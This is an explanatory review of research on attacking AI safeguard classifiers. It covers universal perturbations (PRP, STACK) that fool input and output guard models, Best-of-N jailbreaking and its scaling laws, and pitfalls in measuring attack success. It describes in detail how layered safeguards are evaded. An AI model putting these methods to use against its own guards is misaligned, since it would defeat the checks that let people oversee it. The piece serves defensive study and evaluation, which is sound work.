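# How well safeguard classifiers hold up under attack: universal perturbations, Best-of-N and adaptive attackers

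## What safeguard classifiers do and how their robustness is measured

A safeguard classifier is a model that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and can block an exchange it scores as harmful. It is separate from the model that writes the answers. Developers train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. The classifier is a second barrier for when that training fails.

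Many safeguard classifiers are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict instead of a reply. These are called guard models, and the best-known publicly downloadable family is Meta's Llama Guard (2023). Companies also build private classifiers for their own products, such as those that Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced for Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

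### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clean a rusty pan. An input classifier scores the request from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely harmful. If the score reached a threshold, the system would refuse without running the answering model. Here the score is low, so the answering model writes a reply. An output classifier then scores the reply, and the user gets it if that score is also below the output classifier's threshold.

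McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write such a guarded system as a function wrapped around the answering model. Let m be the answering model, f and g the input and output classifiers, and s and t their thresholds. The system G then treats a request q as follows:

G(q) = m(q) if f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t; otherwise G(q) = a refusal.

An attacker therefore needs a message that scores low, that the answering model still understands and obeys, and that leads to a useful reply which also scores low. McKenzie and colleagues judge the reply against the original, undisguised request, so a reply that gets through because it is off topic does not count as a success.

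A chatbot usually displays its reply as it writes, so some output classifiers update their score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and can cut the reply off midway. An exchange classifier receives the request and reply together, which helps when the reply looks innocent on its own, for instance because the user has asked for code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a classifier needing little compute before one needing more. Whatever the first classifier flags goes to the second instead of straight to a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first.

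### The price of a stricter threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones, which are far more numerous. In a hypothetical service with one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a very good classifier might catch 99 of the harmful ones and have a false positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly flags) of 0.05%. It would still flag about 500 harmless exchanges, so roughly five of every six exchanges it blocked would be harmless. If the operator lowered the threshold to catch the last harmful exchange and the false positive rate rose to 1%, the service would block about 10,000 harmless exchanges.

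Published tests differ widely in how they set this trade-off. McKenzie and colleagues set every defence they compared to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless requests, a rate they call "impractically high for most applications". In the invented service, that rate would mean about 150,000 wrongful refusals. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. A classifier that blocks most attacks at a 15% false positive rate may let far more through at 0.1%, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

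### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends on the attack and the defence, but also heavily on choices the tester makes.

Attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the set of requests tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had compiled for a large comparison of jailbreaks. With no attack, the models in that comparison had "failed" on between 31% and 52% of them. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the paper found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such a list is poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

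Using a stricter list of harmful requests can raise or lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). McKenzie and colleagues tested the same defences on a general set of 313 harmful requests and on a set restricted to requests with no innocent use. Most of the defences did worse on the stricter set, but the ASR against their best one fell to zero.

The number of tries matters at least as much. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own jailbreak and 0.31 for a rival, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's team gave its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one response.

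Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat each request 50 times, without a jailbreak, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single try. The two runs used different judges and different randomness settings for replies, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the extra tries.

A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether each answer is harmful, and its errors affect the measured success rate. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly counts a share h of the successful attacks but also wrongly counts a share a of the failed ones, the expected measured rate is hα + a(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge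 overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

Real judges may be much worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges, including the guard model Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers from various attacks, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals and made the result harsher than it would be on all answers. But those marked answers are the ones that make up a reported ASR. Attacks that rely on many tries gain most from the errors, since each try gives the judge another chance to wrongly mark an answer as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to N random variations of a request, went from the highest ASR to the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's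 mistakes.

The attacker's access is the remaining choice:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has the classifier's internals and can calculate which changes to a text will lower its score.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only send queries. Some systems return a score, which reveals whether a change helped even when the message stays blocked. Others return only a verdict.
- In a transfer attack the attacker works on a substitute model and reuses the result on the target.

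McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can tell which component blocked them from attackers who can't. Defeating the components one at a time is harder if all refusals look alike. Open guard models are at a disadvantage because anyone can download one and attack it white-box.

Even a carefully measured ASR doesn't show whether the successes came from one method. An attacker could reach 100% with a single trick that works on every request, or by luckily finding a different trick for each one. Sharma and colleagues focus on the single trick, or universal jailbreak, which they define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers. They reason that a non-expert attempting something like a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and cannot check the answers, so one leaked reply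 is much less useful than a method that keeps working.

The last distinction is between static tests and adaptive attacks. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and a classifier that fails one has a real weakness. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have trained the classifier on the same attacks.

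### Two tests of open guard models

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, once each. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections. The other 145 were new, and about half of them presented a request as research or as corporate security work. Young measured accuracy, the share of prompts, harmful and harmless together, on which the verdict was right. Five of the ten models show the pattern:

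| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts (%) | Accuracy, new prompts (%) | Harmful prompts caught, whole set (%) | Harmless prompts passed, whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 97.3 |

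Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the best of the ten overall and had the largest drop, 57.2 points. Young suspects that its training data included the public prompts or similar ones, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this.

The accuracy gaps need careful interpretation because the public portion includes about 500 harmless conversations and the new portion only ten harmless prompts. This difference raises permissive models' accuracy on the public portion. A rough correction based on Young's totals (935 harmful prompts, 510 harmless) puts Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate at about 21% or 22% for harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% for harmful new ones. Its 26-point fall in accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's detection rate still drops after the same correction, from about 90% to about a third.

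One of the new prompts counted as an attack is a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. It is hard to see why a model built to catch dangerous content should flag that, so the 33.8% mixes missed attacks with disagreements about what counts as harmful. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points.

Qwen3Guard-8B's scores vary just as widely on other tests. It scores 0.990 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blatantly unsafe requests, and 0.341 on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, according to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing guard model. Verdicts can also change with no attacker involved. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models with added context like the documents a chatbot looks up before answering. On average, this flipped 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on replies.

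Young tried many prompts once each. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, instead altered the 100 requests of SimpleSafetyTests in dozens of ways, with 100 safe prompts as a control. They tested 13 guard models and a general-purpose model under two different instructions. The results for Llama Guard 3 8B are the most telling, because it accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025. It missed 1 of the 100 unaltered requests, 20 when each request contained its most effective typo, and 32 when the requests used hand-written euphemisms. When Bassani and Sanchez put the requests into 84 jailbreak templates from online forums, the ASR averaged 10%, but it was 100% for an attacker who could choose the template for each request, because every request got past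 the model in at least one template.

IBM's Granite Guardian models looked much stronger until they were tested on safe control prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every unsafe request with a typo in it, but it also flagged between 40% and 62% of safe prompts with typos, up from 3% without them. Much of its apparent robustness came from a tendency to flag misspelled prompts, including safe ones.

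Something similar happened with a known jailbreak that wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. The model flagged every request wrapped this way, safe or unsafe. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the wrapping but kept its logic, the model missed up to 98% of the unsafe requests. They think the model may have been trained on the original wrapping, which would explain both results.

Neither study is a full adaptive test. Young used the same prompts for every model. Bassani and Sanchez came closer in one experiment, which searched automatically for a few extra tokens that would flip a guard model's verdict. A single token was enough 44.5% of the time on average, and with four tokens the search succeeded on at least 81% of the requests for every model. But the experiment tested each guard model alone, without an answering model that had to make sense of the altered request or a second classifier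 to check the reply, so these rates may overstate an attacker's success against a complete guarded system. They also come from 100 blatant requests, and Bassani and Sanchez warn against reading the good scores as general robustness, since subtler requests would probably be harder to catch.

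## Universal perturbations that fool a guard model on almost any text

A universal perturbation is a fixed string that makes a classifier misjudge almost any text containing it. An attacker can find the string once and reuse it, which is faster than disguising harmful requests one at a time. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2024) shows how such a string can defeat an output classifier, even though the attacker doesn't write the replies that the classifier checks.

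### The two conditions

Most jailbreaks of the time disguised only the request. They got the answering model to comply, but the guard model then received an openly harmful answer. GCG, a well-known automated jailbreak, adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. It succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Guanaco 13B, but on only 14% when a second model, Vicuna 33B, checked the answers.

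PRP puts the disguise into the reply. As before, m is the answering model, g the output classifier and t its threshold; a plus sign joins two texts. The attack needs two things:

1. A string u such that g(u + r) < t for any reply r. The guard model then passes whatever follows u.
2. An opening text v such that m(v + q) = u + m(q) for any request q. The answering model then begins its reply with u and continues as it would have done anyway.

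If both conditions hold, the guard model receives u + m(q) and passes it. Any request that gets a harmful answer from the unguarded model then gets the same answer from the guarded system. PRP bypasses only the guard, so the attacker still needs an ordinary jailbreak if the answering model refuses the plain request. In practice, the strings meet both conditions only some of the time.

One string can plausibly meet the first condition because of how guard models reach a verdict. The guard models that Mangaokar and colleagues attacked are language models that read a text and then predict a word such as "yes" or "no". Every token in the text, even one that means nothing to a human reader, shifts the probabilities of those two words. The attacker needs tokens that shift the prediction towards "not harmful" enough to outweigh the harmful content. Young found a related weakness in two of the ten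 newer guard models, which sometimes responded to a prompt with harmful content instead of classifying it.

Splitting the problem in two also avoided a technical obstacle. Attacks like GCG use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. But the guard model classifies a reply that the answering model has written by choosing one token after another, and gradients can't pass through those choices. PRP needs a search only for the first condition, which involves the guard model alone. For the second, Mangaokar and colleagues used the tendency of language models to continue a pattern. They showed the answering model a few harmless example exchanges in which each reply began with the string.

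### What PRP achieved

Most of the tests used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Three of the answering models were trained to refuse such requests, and three had little or no such training. Four of the guards were general-purpose models instructed to judge whether a text was harmful, and the fifth was Llama Guard. None of the systems had an input classifier.

In the hardest setting, the attacker had no access to the guard model and worked out the string on four smaller open models. The table gives some of the results. The first four rows combine PRP with PAP, a jailbreak that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Their requests come from the PAP paper. The Mistral rows use the AdvBench requests without a jailbreak, because Mistral 7B answered nearly all of them without one.

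| Answering model | Guard model | ASR, no guard (%) | ASR, guard, no PRP (%) | ASR, guard, PRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 0 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | Gemini Pro | 66 | 50 | 74 |
| Vicuna 33B | GPT-3.5 | 88 | 12 | 88 |
| Guanaco 13B | GPT-3.5 | 84 | 4 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | 99 | 13 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini Pro | 99 | 4 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | 99 | 8 | 66 |

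GPT-3.5 was the best guard against ordinary attacks, but PRP removed nearly all of its advantage. Access to a guard's internals helped the attacker in some cases. For example, access to those of the Llama 2 70B guard raised the ASR in the last row from 66% to 98%.

When Mangaokar and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided search with random changes, the attack worked about as well and sometimes better. Against Guanaco 13B with Vicuna 33B as its guard, GCG combined with PRP succeeded 83% of the time with gradients and 91% with random search. Llama Guard, the only purpose-built guard model in the tests, let through 48% of Mistral's answers before the attack, and 91% and 93% after the two versions of it. Keeping a guard model's weights private therefore helps little if outsiders can still query it for output probabilities, which these black-box tests gave the attacker along with the guard's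 verdicts.

### Why a longer string isn't always better

A longer string has more influence on the guard model, but the answering model is more likely to miscopy it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a short string fools the guard 50% of the time and the answering model copies it correctly 95% of the time. If the two are independent and a miscopied string never works, the attack succeeds 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 48% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a medium string with 85% for both succeeds 72% of the time. A long string that fools the guard 98% of the time, but that the answering model copies correctly only 40% of the time, succeeds 39% of the time.

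Mangaokar and colleagues measured the two rates separately at several lengths and likewise found that an intermediate length worked best. Because the rates multiply, a defender can also weaken the attack by lowering only one of them. If the answering model reproduced the medium string only 20% of the time, the attack's success rate would fall from 72% to 17% without any improvement in the guard model.

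### How far to trust the numbers

PRP's success rates are probably too high. Mangaokar and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so a useless or off-topic reply could count as a successful attack. A guard model would be right to pass such a reply, so part of the rise from 0% to 80% may not be a failure of the guard.

The 80% is also higher than the persuasion attack's 66% with no guard. A guard can only block replies, so something else must have raised the rate. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest the example exchanges may have "warmed up" the answering model and made it more willing to comply. A test with the same examples but without the string would separate the two effects.

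I doubt that these problems explain the whole result.

Mangaokar and colleagues also attached strings by hand to harmful replies, so that the result didn't depend on the answering model's compliance. Longer strings still got more of those replies past the guard. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from early 2024 or before, so PRP's exact rates are of little use for judging current systems.

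### Adding an input classifier

In PRP, the attacker's message has to carry the strange string, the example exchanges and the harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues note that an input classifier could easily block such a suspicious message. Their own attack, STACK (short for "staged attack"), published in 2025 and revised in February 2026, adds a universal perturbation that gets the message past the input classifier. The message also needs a reworded request that the answering model will answer, and a second string that the model repeats in its reply to get past the output classifier.

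They tested STACK on a guarded system they built. Qwen3-14B answered the queries, and both classifiers were Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose model prompted with instructions and a few examples. The prompted Gemma classifier outperformed every open guard model they tried, including ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same Gemma model.

The main test set was ClearHarm, which has 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, none with an innocent use. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) say they built the set because many requests in other sets have legitimate versions. For example, dropping the word "hate" from a request for a bot that automates hate speech turns it into an ordinary programming question, but the answer still helps the attacker. Persuasion attacks look strong on such requests because rewording can remove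 the visible harm.

On ClearHarm, the persuasion attack PAP had a 0% success rate against the Gemma system, even with 40 rewordings of each request. The system also blocked nearly everything from Best-of-N and a third standard attack, but STACK had a 71% success rate.

That figure comes from a stricter test than PRP's. An answer counted only if a judge model gave it the maximum harmfulness rating, and McKenzie and colleagues first removed the attack string from the answer so that it couldn't fool the judge as well. The impractically strict 15% refusal rate on harmless queries also favoured the defender.

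Other choices favoured the attacker. The 71% comes from the best of four final pairs of strings, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, and the classifiers were small. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a summary for general readers, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) add that they didn't generate the extensive training data that goes into a system like Anthropic's, and that they tested only weapons-related requests in English.

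In a second version of STACK, which used transfer, McKenzie and colleagues found the strings on a substitute system with Qwen3 classifiers and simpler instructions, then used them on the Gemma system, where the ASR was 33%. The attack still relied on some access to the target, because they saved time by checking candidate strings against its individual classifiers. They argue that an attacker could test pairs of strings on the complete system instead. The transferred string for the output classifier worked only when it came after the harmful content, so they expect this version to fail against classifiers that check a reply as the model writes it.

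The direct attack took 507 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and the transfer attack took 15. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, they cost about $1,000 and $30, and the strings can be reused on new requests. The direct attack also requires many queries to the target, which the operator might notice. The transfer attack needs only the 40 rewordings per request, so monitoring is less likely to catch it.

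### What defenders can change

The direct version of STACK depends on knowing which layer blocked each attempt, so McKenzie and colleagues' first recommendation is to make all refusals look the same, whether they come from a classifier or from the answering model. Response times can also reveal which layer it was, so they suggest running every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it.

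This advice has a drawback for legitimate customers. According to Anthropic's current developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the Claude API marks a classifier's refusal with a special code and names the policy category, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Developers use the code to detect blocked requests and retry them on another model, but an attacker can also use it to learn that a classifier rather than the model blocked a request.

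McKenzie and colleagues' second recommendation is to keep safeguard classifiers unlike anything public. They advise against releasing a production classifier or a close relative, and against offering the classifier as a separate moderation service. They also suggest fine-tuning on private data or starting from a private base model.

Keeping a guard model private may not be enough to protect it, since strings from small open models fooled GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, both private, in the PRP tests. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that differences between models matter more than secrecy. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested altered images that make guard models flag safe content as unsafe, the reverse of a jailbreak. The alterations worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were designed for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other guard models. The paper attributes the gap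 to the different components the models use to process images. Text attacks may behave differently, since text guard models don't have these components.

A defender can also change what the classifier reads. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that it had replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half in tests with human attackers but required 50% more computing. McKenzie and colleagues avoided exchange classifiers in their own system because they also read the attacker's text, so a string that fools the input classifier might fool the exchange classifier too.

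Despite the 71%, McKenzie and colleagues recommend layered safeguards. Their system stopped the standard attacks on ClearHarm, and even STACK succeeded less often against it than PAP did against the unguarded model. They describe this as partial protection.

The amount of protection depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

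p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna 7B. Estimates that combined the safeguards' separate results were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. Most layers also added little protection. Under one automated attack, a guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while the next best safeguard only cut it to 65%. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the same guard model 19% of the time.

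## Best-of-N: how success grows with repeated tries

Best-of-N is a cruder attack than PRP or STACK. The attacker makes random changes to a harmful request, sends it, and starts again with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attacker has made N tries. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals or scores, and each try is independent of the earlier ones.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They scrambled letters and switched capitals at random in text requests, showed models pictures of the requests in varying fonts, sizes and colours, and played recordings of them at varying speeds and pitches over background noise. Text requests got up to 10,000 tries each, and pictures and recordings up to 7,200. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers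 read every answer it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the harmful request.

| Model | ASR, text (%) | ASR, pictures (%) | ASR, recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each of the 159 requests once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. Most of the successes took far fewer than 10,000 tries. After 100 tries, the ASR was already 41% on Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, and the 100-try attack on GPT-4o cost $9.

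Randomly changing the request worked better than repetition alone. With 500 tries on text, Best-of-N's ASR was 3.5 to 22 times that of sending the same unaltered request 500 times. But the successes were hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer on average only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. They also found no clear link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. An attacker with twenty questions therefore has to run twenty searches, which makes Best-of-N much less convenient than a universal jailbreak.

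These results are for 2024 models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the text version on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. After 1,000 tries, the ASR was 89% according to one automated judge and 93% according to another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured ASRs of 62% to 92% after 100 tries on three small open models from 2024.

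Neither team tested a leading model of 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers newer models but different attacks. The strongest attack succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Those are rates per attempt, while Best-of-N's are rates per request after many attempts, so they can't be compared directly.

### Repeated tries against a guarded system

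The 2024 experiment mostly tested the models' own refusals. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same. They also reached an attack success rate of 67% on Cygnet, a commercial system with some undisclosed defences, after adjusting its system prompt. They left a proper test of input and output classifiers to later work.

McKenzie and colleagues ran such a test as a baseline for STACK. They used a slightly modified Best-of-N to attack Qwen3-14B, protected by a different guard model each time. Many of these systems did very badly against Best-of-N and the two other standard attacks. The system with the prompted Gemma 2 classifier did best, with a headline ASR of 0% on ClearHarm, though it had the same 15% refusal rate on harmless requests.

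One likely reason for the good result is that Best-of-N, unlike PRP and STACK, does nothing to disguise the reply from the output classifier.

Each added layer also makes a single try less likely to succeed. Suppose a random variation gets past the input classifier 5% of the time, the model then answers it 10% of the time, and the output classifier misses 2% of those answers. Each try succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. If every request were like this, a test with 100 tries would show an ASR of 1%, and one with 10,000 tries would show 63%. An ASR near zero is therefore reassuring only against attackers who make roughly as many tries as the test did, or fewer. But if the output classifier catches every harmful answer to a particular request, more tries won't help. An operator may also notice an account that sends thousands of blocked requests.

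Zhang and colleagues tested how random variation affects a guard model that checked requests to Llama 3.1 8B but not its replies. An attacker who sent the same text 100 times for each request got harmful answers to 13 of 100 requests. Varying the text on each try, with the rest of the attack unchanged, raised that to 57. Repeating a text doesn't help an attacker get past a classifier that always gives it the same verdict, but each new variation is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Standardising capitals and spacing before the check didn't make any of the original Best-of-N variations identical, so it didn't remove those chances.

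They also compared Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model, with SAGE, a defence that has the answering model itself assess the request before replying. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 tries per request, the attacker had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard.

The answering model generates SAGE's verdict as part of its text, with the usual randomness, so a request that SAGE blocks once may get through the next time. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same request. They didn't measure how much delay or how many wrongful refusals this would add. Their comparison is also a good reason to distrust "percentage of attacks blocked" as a measure of safety, since an attacker with many tries needs only one success.

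### The fitted law

Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR on most models rose along a predictable curve:

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and type of input. The left side is zero when the ASR is 100%, so it measures how far the ASR is from 100%. It falls as a power of N, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. A larger b means extra tries help more.

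The two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can illustrate the power law −log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b). At N = 100 the ASR was 41%, and −log(0.41) ≈ 0.89. At N = 10,000 it was 78%, and −log(0.78) ≈ 0.25. A hundredfold increase in tries thus divided −log(ASR) by about 3.6, so 100^b ≈ 3.6 and b ≈ 0.28. Substituting b and the N = 100 values into the power law gives a ≈ 3.2.

With these constants, the ASR would be about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds less than the one before, and reaching 99% would take about a billion tries. These numbers come from a line through two points, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted their lines to whole curves.

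They also used the law to forecast the final ASR from only the first 1,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across models and types of input. That is accurate enough to be useful to a developer who can't run 10,000 tries per request, but the forecasts were consistently too low where the final ASR was high.

The constants also depend on the attack. Combining Best-of-N with a second jailbreak cut the number of tries needed for a 74% ASR on Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274, so a curve measured for plain Best-of-N doesn't apply to the combined attack.

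### Why the hardest requests matter most

The power law is odd because if each try at a request succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that the failure rate for individual requests did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average over requests.

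The explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average share of requests that survive N tries is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1),

which is a power law for large N. A request with p = 0.5, the average in this example, has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 10 tries. For the whole set, it takes 999 tries to bring the surviving share down to 0.1%. The easy requests fall almost at once, and what remains after N tries is mostly requests with p around 1/N or less.

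Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), and under mild conditions only then. An exponent below 1, like the 0.28 in the illustration, means very hard requests are common. With an exponent of 0.28, the share of requests with p below one in 100,000 would be about 28% of the share with p below one in 1,000.

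This also explains an exception in the original data. The ASR on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed tries, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the curve. Requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, and Hughes and colleagues found that rank correlations in difficulty between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8.

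The average success rate per try can mislead a defender. Suppose two systems each stop 99% of tries. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through the first system on each try, about 63% of requests will get through within 100 tries. If the second system always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the rest, only that 1% will get through, whether the attacker makes one try or 100.

### A dispute about the shape of the curve

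Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from n tries on each request. If U(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n tries, the forecast for a larger number N is

U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how common the very hard requests are. With 60% unbroken after 100 tries and α = 0.4, for instance, about 24% would remain after 1,000.

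The method used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over three attacks, two models and two judges. A simpler method, which gave each request the success rate from its first 100 tries, was off by 12.04 points. It predicted that any request without a success in those tries would never succeed.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent like the one in Feng and colleagues' formula. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000 according to one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 according to a stricter one. Biroli's alternative model assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. Fitted to at most 100 variations per request and tested on up to 10,000, the model misestimated the share of requests still unbroken by a factor of about 1.2 on two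 Qwen models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

A rising exponent would mean that large numbers of tries work better than a fixed power law implies. If it applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the illustration's estimate of a billion tries would be far too high. The earlier forecasts are consistent with a rising exponent. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where the ASR was high, and Feng and colleagues' were too low in three of four tests of random text changes. This is suggestive, but Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of those experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker can't do. A smaller check with ordinary text changes supported the same general model.

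The dispute also covers what happens after very many tries. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report that the unbroken share can switch from a power law to an exponential fall when optimised attack strings are added to requests for weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. In their explanation, a strong enough attack keeps p above some minimum even for the safest request, so no nearly unbreakable requests remain to slow the fall.

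Biroli thinks the switch may come from using too few requests. Any finite test set has a hardest request, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining survival after enough tries, and the curve for a single request is exponential. When Biroli drew smaller random subsets from 400 requests, the switch came earlier.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since an attack that makes every request easier also uses up a small test set in fewer tries. A larger set of requests would help separate them. If the switch keeps moving to higher N as the set grows, Biroli is right about its cause, but if it stays at the same N, the minimum chance of success is real. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, which rises with the attacker's computing resources and then levels off.

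The argument over which curve fits best matters for choosing a safeguard mainly when someone extrapolates. All these curves can look similar over the range of tries used to fit them but very different at a hundred times as many tries.

### How judges' mistakes add up

Judges' errors affect all of these curves because false alarms build up over repeated tries. Biroli had two automated judges score the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B. Granite Guardian 3.0 2B flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, while a classifier made for HarmBench flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand in a blind audit. Only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful by Biroli's labels, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. But the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite Guardian caught 85%.

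The errors were worst on the 20 hardest requests, which matter most at the end of the curve. Of 97 answers to these requests that only Granite Guardian had flagged, two were harmful. It falsely flagged about 1.4% of answers to these requests. At that rate, a request that the model never actually answers would still have a 76% chance of being counted as broken within 100 tries. All 400 requests counted as broken within 10,000 tries under Granite Guardian's verdicts, but 39 never did when Biroli required both judges to agree.

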